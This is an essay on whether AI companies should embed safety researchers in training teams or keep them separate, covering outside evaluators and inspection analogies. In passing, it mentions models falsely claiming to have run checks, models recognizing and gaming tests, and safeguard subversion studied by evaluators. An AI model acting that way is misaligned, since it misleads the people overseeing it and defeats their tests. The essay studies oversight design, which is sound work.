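| Arrangement | Hazard reaches the executive | She acts | Hazard stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded staff only | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
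| Separate team only | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Both, working independently | 1 − (0.6 × 0.64) = 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Embedded staff only, with a more responsive executive | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Both, with embedded staff telling the separate team everything they notice | 0.88 × 0.9 = 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Both, working independently, with a more responsive executive | 0.62 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

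With only one group, the two structures do almost equally well, for opposite reasons. With both, a hazard fails to reach the executive only if neither group reports it, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.64, or about 0.38. If the same reluctant executive stays in charge, the company then stops 31 percent of hazards, about one and a half times as many as with embedded staff alone. It would stop more, 36 percent, with embedded staff alone and an executive who acts on nine reports in ten. Who has the authority to decide, and whether they use it, therefore matters at least as much as where the researchers sit.

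Communication between the two groups also helps more than it seems to. If embedded researchers can quietly pass on everything they notice, the two groups together notice 88 percent of hazards (1 − 0.2 × 0.6), and the separate team reports nine in ten of those. The company then stops 40 percent of hazards without hiring anyone else or changing its executive. This is the best argument for dual reporting, because a researcher whose second manager works in the safety organization has an ordinary reason to share what they notice with it.

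The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes, for example, that the two groups miss different hazards. If both report only the obvious ones, the embedded staff could already have reported everything the separate team reports, and having both would stop no more than 20 percent of hazards. Each group may also be less careful because the other exists. If embedded staff report only 40 percent of what they notice, and the separate team notices only 30 percent of hazards, the share of hazards that having both would stop falls from 31 percent to 25 percent.

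Two groups also raise more false alarms. An executive who has dealt with twenty false alarms this month may act on fewer of the real warnings, and if she acts on only a third of the real ones, the advantage of having both groups almost disappears. But two warnings from people with different interests may convince her when one would not.

Finally, the model counts a hazard stopped in week two the same as one stopped in week ten, and a minor fault the same as a catastrophe. It also leaves out cost. The second group's salaries could instead pay for more chips for the first group's tests, and the table doesn't show which would help more.

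### Assessors on another organization's payroll

Unlike a company's own safety staff, embedded outside assessors don't work for its chief executive, and they can tell the public at least part of what they find. In the model's terms, they add another chance of noticing a hazard and a way of reporting it that doesn't end with the company's executives.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. Testers may also get misleading results if the model can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluation, but the argument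 is much the same as the one for embedding a company's own staff early.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month later, explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to see that material and report their conclusions, and it expects them to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially.

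Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch report. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where it does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier, with employee-like access and six people inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions for things such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

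Early results are encouraging about METR's independence but less encouraging about how much readers can check. On November 5, METR published a review of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). An embedded employee could have reached the same view but would have had a harder time publishing it.

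In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. It had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas the October news reports described only limited categories, so the work may have run under different terms. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence was missing. But the more an assessor sees, the more of her evidence the company may want to keep secret, and outsiders end up trusting her judgment instead of checking it.

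### OpenAI's terms

Sam Altman had also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's November 16 agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire offer less than that and differ considerably from each other.

Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, and one of their questions is whether training itself encourages models to subvert their safeguards (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). According to the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines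 to confirm this and Apollo Research can't find the logs, Apollo Research can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't disclose what the engineer said.

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. Its staff can read models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models outsiders know least about. It takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

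Under Transluce's terms, the unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there directly. This may be worth more than extra access because it gives Transluce a route around the chief executive, which a safety team inside the research organization doesn't get from its reporting line.

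METR can set its own priorities within the agreed scope, but OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR have only preliminarily agreed on METR's second assessment, which covers monitoring. thezvi thinks Goodfire's agreement looks like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

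### The objections and OpenAI's reply

Critics mostly accept that the four organizations are credible but object to the terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide much of what the assessors investigate, or set different terms for each of them. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem able to interview employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

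Von Arx's objection matters because an embedded researcher is useful largely for hearing things that nobody puts in a report. An assessor who has no access to the company's chat, and who can talk freely only to approved people, may be embedded without being close enough to the team to hear much of this. In Woods's terms, she is independent but only partly informed and hardly involved.

thezvi reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired consider the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why OpenAI and outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access at all after that promise. The three may have reasons to be harsh on their former employer, but they also worked closely with the METR team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether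 OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. He is still glad the assessments are happening.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. The point about standards is fair, and companies have good security reasons to limit access to their systems. But there were no standards two months earlier either, when Altman promised more than OpenAI later offered, so their absence doesn't explain the difference.

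Even with generous access, outside teams would still be too small. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had a total of six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs similarly said of Anthropic's arrangement that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

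Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. JP Morgan had about 110 examiners in 2012, according to Compliance Week, but reportedly none in the chief investment office, where the bank's losses occurred. Having more examiners helps only if they look in the right place, and OpenAI has a large say in where its examiners look.

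Bank examiners also have legal authority, while an AI assessor needs the company to invite her back. That gives her a reason to be agreeable even if she takes no payment. Short postings make her less likely to adopt the company's views, but six weeks is very little time to learn how a company trains its models. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce has said that before then it will publish which access requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

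## What each structure teaches a new safety researcher about the job

In her first six months, a new researcher can usually learn how a company trains its models. She also learns what her colleagues expect of her, mostly without anyone explaining it. Suppose a company hires Ruth, who has just finished a doctorate on models that cheat at their tasks, and she could join either the post-training team or a separate safety organization. The company plans to launch a model at the end of her fourth month. In her sixth month, its executives will decide whether to train another one with ten times the computing power.

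### Ruth on the post-training team

On her first day, an engineer who has been on the team for two years helps her set up the code. He informally becomes her trainer, showing her how to start a training job, which tests people trust, and which ones they ignore because they fail at random. Nobody defines safety work for her, so she picks up a definition from what he does when something goes wrong, which is to look for a fix that won't disturb the rest of the model.

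A new safety researcher on a capabilities team goes to a team meeting every morning and a launch review every Thursday. In her second month, she notices that the model claims to have run checks it never ran. She changes the scoring to penalize false claims, which become rarer, and the benchmark scores hold. Her manager praises her in front of the whole team. In her third month, she writes a memo arguing that the team's tests can't tell an honest model from one that has learned to recognize the tests. Two people tell her it's interesting, but nobody acts on it because the launch is four weeks away. By then she works most evenings, like everyone else, and she is proud of the model when it launches.

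In her sixth month, Ruth starts to doubt the larger run, because the problem in her memo would be worse in a more capable model. She tells her manager, who has been waiting for that model since before she arrived. He agrees that the problem is real and asks her to plan a way of catching it in the new model. She is glad to have the project, but nobody above her manager ever hears that she thought the run might be a mistake.

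### Ruth in the separate organization

In the other version, Ruth joins a safety organization of 25 people on a different floor. A senior researcher gives her a reading list, much of it written by members of the group, and meets her every week. On Mondays she goes to a seminar where people look for flaws in each other's experiments. They praise her when she finds a new way that a model fails and explains it well in writing. Her deadlines are a conference submission and a quarterly report to the executives, so the launch doesn't affect her evenings. She runs most of her experiments on last year's model because she is still waiting for access to the new one.

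When she starts to doubt the larger run, she tells the head of safety over lunch. He agrees at once. Most of the group has had the same doubts for a year, and he has already raised them with the chief executive twice. He asks whether she has any evidence from the newest model. She has none. The post-training team could help her get some, but they know her group mainly for a critical report it circulated a week before the last launch.

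### How shipping pressure works from day to day

People can feel pressure to ship even when nobody bullies them. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year there, describes building the first version of Codex, the company's programming agent. About 17 people took it from the first lines of code to launch in seven weeks. He worked until 11 or midnight most nights, with a newborn at home, because "every week counted". He calls the launch one of the highlights of his career. People who work like this usually like each other and want the product to succeed, and a safety researcher among them will probably want it too.

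With two weeks left before a launch, people ask how to fix a fault in time, whereas without a launch date they might ask what is wrong and whether the model should ship at all. If a proper repair takes six weeks and a patch takes one, the team discusses only the patch and puts the repair on the list for the next version, which has a launch date of its own. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a fix people make urgently to unblock a launch is often "less deep and effective" than one they prepared earlier.

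Friendship makes it harder to object. On a team of 17, the size of the Codex group, a retest that delays everyone by three days loses the team up to 51 days of work. Ruth will see the people who lose those days at the next morning's meeting, and some of them helped her when she was new. She'll probably never meet the users the fault might hurt. Most worries are small, and even a brave researcher might let a small one go.

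The launch is also the default, so whoever wants to delay it has to prove that something is wrong, as the engineers worried about Columbia's wing had to. Ruth may not be able to prove it. If a fault appears in one attempt in a thousand and she has time to read only 300 before launch, about three times in four she won't see it at all, and her colleagues will reasonably feel reassured. Putting a number on her worry doesn't help much either. A 5 percent chance of a serious fault may well justify a delay, but if the team asks her whether the fault is real and she says "5 percent", most people will hear a no.

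Each launch then becomes the standard for the next. A team that accepts a failure rate 20 percent higher than the last at each of five launches ends up with about two and a half times the original rate (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5), although no single decision looked reckless.

Promotions reinforce this. According to *Reflections on OpenAI*, the company has historically promoted leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out. At her review, a researcher can point to a change she made to the scoring, but if she persuaded the team to wait and nothing bad happened, she can't show that waiting prevented any harm.

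Ruth still cares about safety, but she comes to treat the company's plan, including the larger run, as a given. She sees her job as making each model in the plan as safe as she can in the time available. This is a custodial orientation in Van Maanen and Schein's sense, and she may do the job extremely well.

### Room to invent

The same post can make her inventive about training. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who joined Anthropic in 2025, writes in *Career Update* that he wanted to influence the design of frontier models before companies deployed them, and that he considers himself better at building things than at advising others. An embedded post suits such a person, and so does a culture where people don't wait for instructions. OpenAI had three or four internal prototypes before it decided to launch Codex, and small groups there usually started such projects without asking permission.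 Ruth could try a new scoring rule over a weekend in the same way.

She also learns what makes a safety method usable. Nanda says the people who decide what goes into a frontier model care about four things: whether the method solves a problem that matters to them, how it affects the model's performance, how much it costs to run, and how hard it is to add to the existing code. He thinks academic researchers often neglect the side effects.

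For example, suppose Ruth builds a monitor that catches 90 percent of harmful requests and wrongly stops 1 percent of harmless ones. If a product gets 100 million requests a day and 1,000 of them are harmful, the monitor stops 900 harmful requests and about a million harmless ones. More than 99.9 percent of the requests it stops are harmless, so the product team would quickly switch it off. Ruth would learn this in her first month on the post-training team, but in the separate organization she might publish a paper on the monitor without learning it.

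The new researcher can therefore find new ways to train the company's models while still accepting its goals for them as given. Someone who looks only at her work, which is original and useful, could easily miss that she hasn't questioned those goals.

### A separate group's doctrine

A separate safety organization protects Ruth from the pressure of a launch date, but she still needs her colleagues' good opinion. If the group treats certain beliefs about how AI will go wrong as settled, she will absorb them from the reading list and the seminar. She'll also notice which results excite people. The seminar may spend an hour looking for the mistake in an experiment that finds a model behaves better than the group feared, but only ten minutes if the experiment finds it behaves worse.

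An honest group can mislead itself by checking some results more carefully than others. Suppose its members run ten flawed experiments with reassuring results and ten with alarming ones. If they catch the mistakes in eight of the reassuring experiments but only four of the alarming ones, two false reassurances and six false alarms remain. A newcomer who reads everything the group has published will then have a gloomier picture than the evidence supports.

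Nanda thinks people in AI safety sometimes believe they must present everything as dangerous or nobody will listen. He wants DeepMind's safety team to point out scaremongering, so that colleagues listen when something is worrying. He is mainly concerned with credibility, but a newcomer who hears everything described as dangerous also never learns to tell a large risk from a small one.

In such a group, Ruth may criticize the company's plans every day and still have a custodial orientation, because she has accepted the group's research agenda unchanged. She needs no courage to oppose the larger run, since everyone around her thinks it's a bad idea, but she would need some to tell the senior researcher that his test for deception doesn't measure deception.

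Distance also makes the two groups suspicious of each other. The post-training team hears from the safety organization mostly when there is bad news, so it becomes careful about what it shares. The safety researchers then have to guess at what they can't see, and they tend to guess pessimistically. When one of their reports contains an error, the engineers feel they were right to be careful. Nanda says many machine learning engineers prefer to work on problems they can already see, because future ones are hard to predict, and he considers this extremely reasonable in many contexts. If Ruth knows these engineers only through her safety colleagues' stories, she may mistake this preference for indifference.

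The group doesn't have to turn out this way. DeepMind's safety team has considerable freedom to choose its work, and Nanda's interpretability work now includes methods for Google's products. But his colleagues had to learn what the product teams needed, and a newcomer won't learn that if she stays among other safety researchers.

### Pay, equity and standing

The separate organization has its own managers, but the same company pays everyone. If Ruth holds $2 million in company shares, and a long delay to the larger run would reduce their value by 3 percent, the delay would cost her $60,000 whichever team she was on.

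Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left a grant-making foundation for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character, discusses the conflict in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He decided to accept equity for now and reconsider later, while making sure he could afford to leave. One reason he accepted it was that he could give some of the money away, but a researcher who plans to donate her shares still has a conflict, because she wants them to be worth a lot. He also raises the possibility of paying safety staff entirely in cash, at the same overall level as their colleagues, which a company could do in either structure.

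The comments under his post show how hard it is to know what influences a person. An Anthropic employee was sure that equity hardly affected his judgment. He thought his social environment mattered more, along with having a stable, high-status job and not wanting to hurt people's feelings or say something wrong. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. If the employee is right, Ruth's choice of team matters more than her shares, because it determines whose feelings she worries about. One commenter thought equity could help inside the company, since colleagues may listen to someone who stands to lose money by objecting.

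A safety researcher's professional standing also depends on the company, because she builds her reputation partly by publishing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that there had been a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish about the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Even a safety organization with its own budget may need permission to share its findings.

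Pressure to agree can also come from the whole company. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign after it fired Sam Altman. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the separate Superalignment team, did not sign and said there was pressure to do so, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. He agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter didn't call for an independent new board.

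Newcomers also learn from what happens to their colleagues. In October 2026, after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of them, Jasmine Wang, wrote that those who remained would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied the firings were connected to safety concerns and cited a breach of trust. A new researcher can't easily check who is right and may become more careful either way.

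### Three forms of dissent

Ruth could object to a method, a release, or scaling, the whole project of training ever more capable models. These objections would require different amounts of change from the company, and her place in the company affects each one differently.

| What Ruth thinks | On the post-training team | In the separate organization |
|---|---|---|
| "This scoring rule teaches the model to lie." | Easy to raise, because she can test a better rule and show the team the results | Harder, because she has to persuade people who don't know her to change their own code |
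| "This model isn't ready to launch." | Hard, because her friends' work and her manager's target depend on the launch | Easier, because questioning a launch is part of her job, though she may find out too late |
| "We shouldn't train the larger model at all." | Very hard, because the team's next year of work depends on that model | Easy to say to colleagues, but hard to turn into a decision |

A rule set in advance can help most when a researcher objects to a release. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Nanda notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the framework's early warning for helping with cyberattacks. He sees such frameworks as a way for a company to create "managed crises" on its own terms. If the company has promised to act at a certain score, an embedded researcher only has to report the score, without persuading her friends that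 the danger is real. This moves some of the burden of proof back to the people who want to launch, as long as somebody chose the right threshold and measured the right thing.

A similar rule for scaling would be harder to write, and people who think scaling is dangerous can still accept the usual arguments for it. Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future. He sees no adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and thinks the only viable justification for trying is that someone else might do it anyway. He would like a global agreement to prevent that, but he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should stop on its own today, and he thinks it can be right for people with his views to work there. If Ruth accepts this reasoning, she can believe that the larger run is dangerous and still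 have no particular reason to oppose it.

People who can't accept it often leave. Jan Leike, who led Superalignment, left OpenAI after disagreeing with the company's leaders and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, another safety researcher who left OpenAI, called the race to AGI a risky gamble. Leike had as much separation and seniority as a safety researcher usually gets, so a separate organization doesn't ensure that this kind of dissent changes anything. In a 2024 open letter, a group of AI company employees asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts, according to AI News, which neither version of Ruth has.

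Doubts about scaling seem to get further when they concern a particular run. In August 2026, Altman explained that OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", as thezvi quotes him. The company had paused training for its next model for two weeks and put a larger run on hold while it added safeguards. The decision came from the top and concerned readiness, not whether to build such models. Ruth's manager did something similar on a small scale when he turned her doubt into a plan for catching the problem. That plan may well make the larger model safer, but the company never discusses whether to train it.

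### Changing her mind because she learned something

Ruth may also have become less worried about the larger run because she was wrong before. On the post-training team she has seen how many faults her colleagues catch, how quickly they correct some of them, and how little the model resembles the one she imagined during her doctorate. French-Owen, who worked on products, concluded that OpenAI did more safety work than readers of its online critics might guess. He also reported that it concentrated more on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and bioweapons than on theoretical ones such as an AI seeking power. Someone only repeating the company's line would probably have left that out.

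Carlsmith expects an AI company to be a somewhat closed environment, and most people are easily influenced by those around them. He planned to keep in touch with people who hold other views, and he had already published many of his own. But he refused to promise in advance that he would learn nothing that moved him closer to his colleagues' views. Such a promise would defeat part of the purpose of joining, which is to find out what outsiders have misunderstood.

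Ruth can use probability theory to check her expectations before she starts. Suppose she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the larger run is dangerous. She might expect to be at either 20 or 60 percent after six months on the capabilities team, with equal chances, and the average would still be 40 (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60). Evidence can change her estimate a lot, but she can't reasonably expect it to raise or lower the estimate on average. If she is sure she'll end up at 20, she should either move to 20 now or distrust whatever is going to change her mind. The same applies in the separate organization if she is sure she'll end up at 80.

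The check is less useful afterward, because an honest researcher can end up at 20. It is more suspicious if nearly all newcomers to a team move toward its view, but outsiders may share a mistake that anyone would correct after joining.

What she changed her mind about also matters. Ruth finds out within days whether a new scoring rule works, and within weeks whether users complain about a release. She may get no direct evidence about whether a much larger model would deceive its developers until the company trains one. Her new opinions about methods therefore probably reflect things she saw, while her new opinion about scaling more likely comes from her colleagues' confidence, since she had little direct evidence about it. The separate organization's pessimism deserves the same suspicion.

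When people leave a group, its overall opinion can shift even if nobody changes her mind. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the roughly 30 AGI safety staff Kokotajlo counted at OpenAI had opposed the next training run, and that 12 of the 14 who left were opponents. Opponents would fall from 50 percent of the group to 19 percent (3 of 16). A researcher who joined afterward would find most of her experienced colleagues calm about the run, and might conclude that people worry less once they understand the work.

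Nanda finds it "a bit hard" to hold a very different view from the people around him, though he can do it with effort. He advises people who find it at least as hard against joining a company where few colleagues share their concern about safety. A company could ask Ruth how hard she finds it before deciding where to put her. She may do well on the post-training team for years if she likes arguing with her friends, but if she needs their agreement, she may do better with a shorter posting and a manager outside the team.

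## Evidence on whether working close to a team softens judgment of it

No published study seems to compare embedded safety staff at an AI company with staff in a separate safety organization. So nobody knows whether a safety researcher would become more lenient after a year on a post-training team, or by how much. The evidence comes from other jobs in which people judge those they work close to, such as inspecting factories, reporting on wars, examining banks and checking software for unfairness.

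Two recent papers on AI address related questions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) draws on pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI to argue that outsiders can usefully review how a company uses AI internally. But other organizations employ those outsiders, so the pilots don't compare embedding a company's own safety staff with keeping them separate. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) describes an experiment that varies who reviews a system for safety, but the team members are AI agents building a classifier together. In one version each coding agent has its own reviewer, in another the coders review each other, and in a third a managing agent reviews the work. An AI agent has no promotion to lose, so the experiment can't show how a year of working among friends affects a person's judgment.

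The study includes a control that a study of people should copy. The researchers also tested a single agent whose instructions contained two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety, to check whether a new arrangement helped only because it reminded the agents to care. A company that reorganizes its safety teams usually also announces how much it cares about safety, and the announcement might have its own effect.

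"Softened judgment" could mean that Ruth notices fewer faults, that she notices as many but considers them less serious, or that she thinks as badly of the model as ever but says less about it. The remedy depends on which it is. A newcomer may spot faults Ruth has stopped noticing, but replacing Ruth does little good if she stays quiet out of fear for her promotion and the newcomer has the same fear.

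### Noticing less on the second visit

The best data come from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of plants that make medical devices, because researchers can compare what an investigator found with later recalls of faulty devices. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, made this comparison over a seven-year period. Their data covered 4,767 inspections of 2,244 plants and 2,863 recalls, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017).

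They used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for studying when events happen. It models a plant's hazard, the rate at which recalls occur there at a given moment, as h₀(t) × e^(βx). Here h₀(t) is a baseline that can change over time, and x is a characteristic such as whether the investigator has been to the plant before. If e^β is 1.21, that characteristic goes with a 21 percent higher recall rate at every moment.

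Findings from an FDA investigator's first inspection of a plant predicted later recalls well. When the same investigator returned, the findings were "not nearly as predictive", Ball said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). Recalls also became more common with repeat visits, whatever the investigator reported. According to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*, the hazard of a recall was 21 percent higher when the same person inspected a second time and 57 percent higher after a third.

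The loss of accuracy is the more surprising result, because an investigator who returns to a plant should know it better. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10 percent of plants have a serious problem, and that on her first visit an investigator catches 70 percent of them while wrongly criticizing 10 percent of good plants. A clean report then lowers the chance of a serious problem from 10 percent to 3.6 percent. If she catches only 40 percent on her return, a clean report looks just as reassuring but lowers the chance only to 6.9 percent, nearly twice as high as after the first visit.

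Ball attributes the pattern to complacency among investigators. His co-author Enno Siemsen suggests in Today's Medical Developments that familiarity may allow the plant to relax its standards. In that case, the investigator could be as strict as before, but the people she inspects would have learned what she looks at. Engineers on a post-training team could similarly learn that Ruth always checks for false claims and never reads the code that handles long conversations.

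*A Tale of Repetition*, a study of restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010, found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27 percent more violations than returning ones. After accounting for differences in strictness between inspectors, a new inspector still reported 13 to 18 percent more than the previous one had on her second visit. The researchers ruled out regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the businesses they regulate. They think that restaurants comply with whatever their particular inspector cares about, and that inspectors pay closer attention the first time. An overseer can therefore become lenient without growing fond of anyone. If an embedded safety researcher has become lenient out of boredom, moving her to a different model may help as much as giving her a manager outside the team.

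The FDA study has weaknesses. Of the 4,767 inspections, 3,197 were an investigator's first at that plant, 1,285 were a second and only 285 were a third or later, according to the appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*. The 57 percent figure is therefore based on about 6 percent of the inspections. The FDA also didn't assign investigators at random. If its managers tended to send the same person back to plants that worried them, those plants would have had more recalls anyway. A statistical model that adjusts for a plant's record can't adjust for managers' unrecorded concerns.

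INFORMS reports that rotating FDA investigators among plants could prevent 100 recalls a year, or 20 percent of the total. This estimate is projected from past inspections, and a trial of rotation might find a smaller effect. Still, the results suggest that fresh attention helped inspections more than familiarity with a plant did.

FDA investigators already have most of the independence that supporters of a separate safety organization want. Their employer has no stake in a plant's sales, and they don't share an office with its managers. If an investigator's second inspection of a plant is still less informative than her first, a separate safety organization that keeps sending the same evaluator to the same team should expect some of the same problem, as should outside assessors who return for every model. The study provides much less evidence about embedding. An embedded researcher would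 see her colleagues every day, which might make her far more lenient than an occasional visitor but might also help her find faults that a visitor would miss.

### A more favorable account

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US military attached more than 600 journalists to its units. The journalists ate, slept and traveled with the soldiers, depended on them for protection, and couldn't change units after joining. In *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units*, Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2004) tested whether this affected what they wrote, using 291 articles from four large American newspapers. The articles covered the first five days of operations in the 1991 Gulf War, in Afghanistan in 2001 and in Iraq. Four people rated each article's tone toward the military, how trustworthy any individual soldiers it described seemed, and how much it focused on particular episodes instead of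 the wider war.

| Average rating | Embedded reporters | Other reporters | Status unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone toward the military (7-point scale) | 4.27 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Trustworthiness of the soldiers (5-point scale) | 4.66 | 3.92 | 4.40 |
| Focus on particular episodes (5-point scale) | 4.56 | 2.82 | 3.60 |

The gap in tone is large, about one standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen article by an embedded reporter would be more favorable than one by a non-embedded reporter about 77 percent of the time. But the midpoint of a seven-point scale is 4, so embedded reporters were close to neutral on average and the others were mildly critical. The study doesn't show which group was right. Embedded reporters may have liked the soldiers too much, or they may have seen good conduct that reporters elsewhere had no chance to see.

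The raters were Department of Defense public affairs staff taking a course at the University of Oklahoma. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the ratings but argue that it would have affected both groups of articles. Their argument holds only if the raters treated the groups alike, but the raters could tell which reporters were embedded because they took this information from the articles.

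The comparison also mixes three wars. The 271 articles rated for tone are the total for Iraq, Afghanistan and the Gulf War, so many of the articles by other reporters must be about the earlier wars. It also seems that not all 94 embedded articles came from Iraq. If they did, the other 26 articles about Iraq would have to average 1.6 to bring that war's overall average to 3.70, and no group in the study scored close to that low. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences between the wars. Coverage of Iraq as a whole was no more favorable than coverage of the other two, although it had far more embedded reporters.

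Later research supports the basic result. It found that embedded newspaper reporters were still more favorable than others during the occupation of Iraq, more than a year after the invasion, and that television reports showed a similar gap.

The speed of the effect makes it hard to apply to AI companies. Five days is very little time to adopt a unit's values, even for the 238 journalists who had trained at military boot camps beforehand. Pfau and colleagues suggest that people come to trust each other quickly when they are in danger. A post-training team isn't in physical danger, so Ruth's loyalties would probably grow more slowly, but her posting would also last much longer.

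The ratings for particular episodes may be the most relevant to AI. Embedded reporters knew a great deal about one unit and little about how the war was going. Ruth could likewise describe every fault in one model's scoring rules without knowing that two other teams' models had the same weakness. An executive who relied on her would then get too favorable a picture, even though her judgment of the team had not softened.

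### Seeing a fault and saying less

Bank examiners are the closest case to embedded outside assessors, since they can work inside a bank for years while a public institution pays them. In 2009, after the financial crisis, New York Fed president William Dudley asked David Beim of Columbia Business School to study systemic risk (Beim, 2014). That year, Beim and Christopher McCurdy found that examiners deferred too much to the banks they supervised, and that New York Fed staff hesitated to contradict their own superiors.

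The report relied on what people at the New York Fed said about their work and didn't compare examiners stationed inside banks with examiners who visited. It therefore doesn't show how many problems examiners missed, or whether they would have found more from a distance. Hindsight may also have made its findings harsher, because by 2009 people knew which risks had led to disaster.

If examiners defer to a bank because they spend too much time there, rotation or distance might help. But reluctance to contradict their own superiors has nothing to do with the bank and could occur in any organization. In an earlier project for the New York Fed, Beim had proposed that examiners look first at how a bank planned to make money and what risks that involved, and he believes this changed how they worked. But a better method does little good if an examiner doesn't want to tell her boss what it revealed.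 A separate safety organization could have the same problem if its head prefers to stay on good terms with the chief executive.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, describe this reluctance inside technology companies. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and workshops. The staff worked on questions such as whether a product treated some groups of users unfairly, at companies with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Colleagues generally agreed with their aims, but applying them was harder because companies put launches first, rewarded measurable results, and reorganized frequently, which broke up working relationships.

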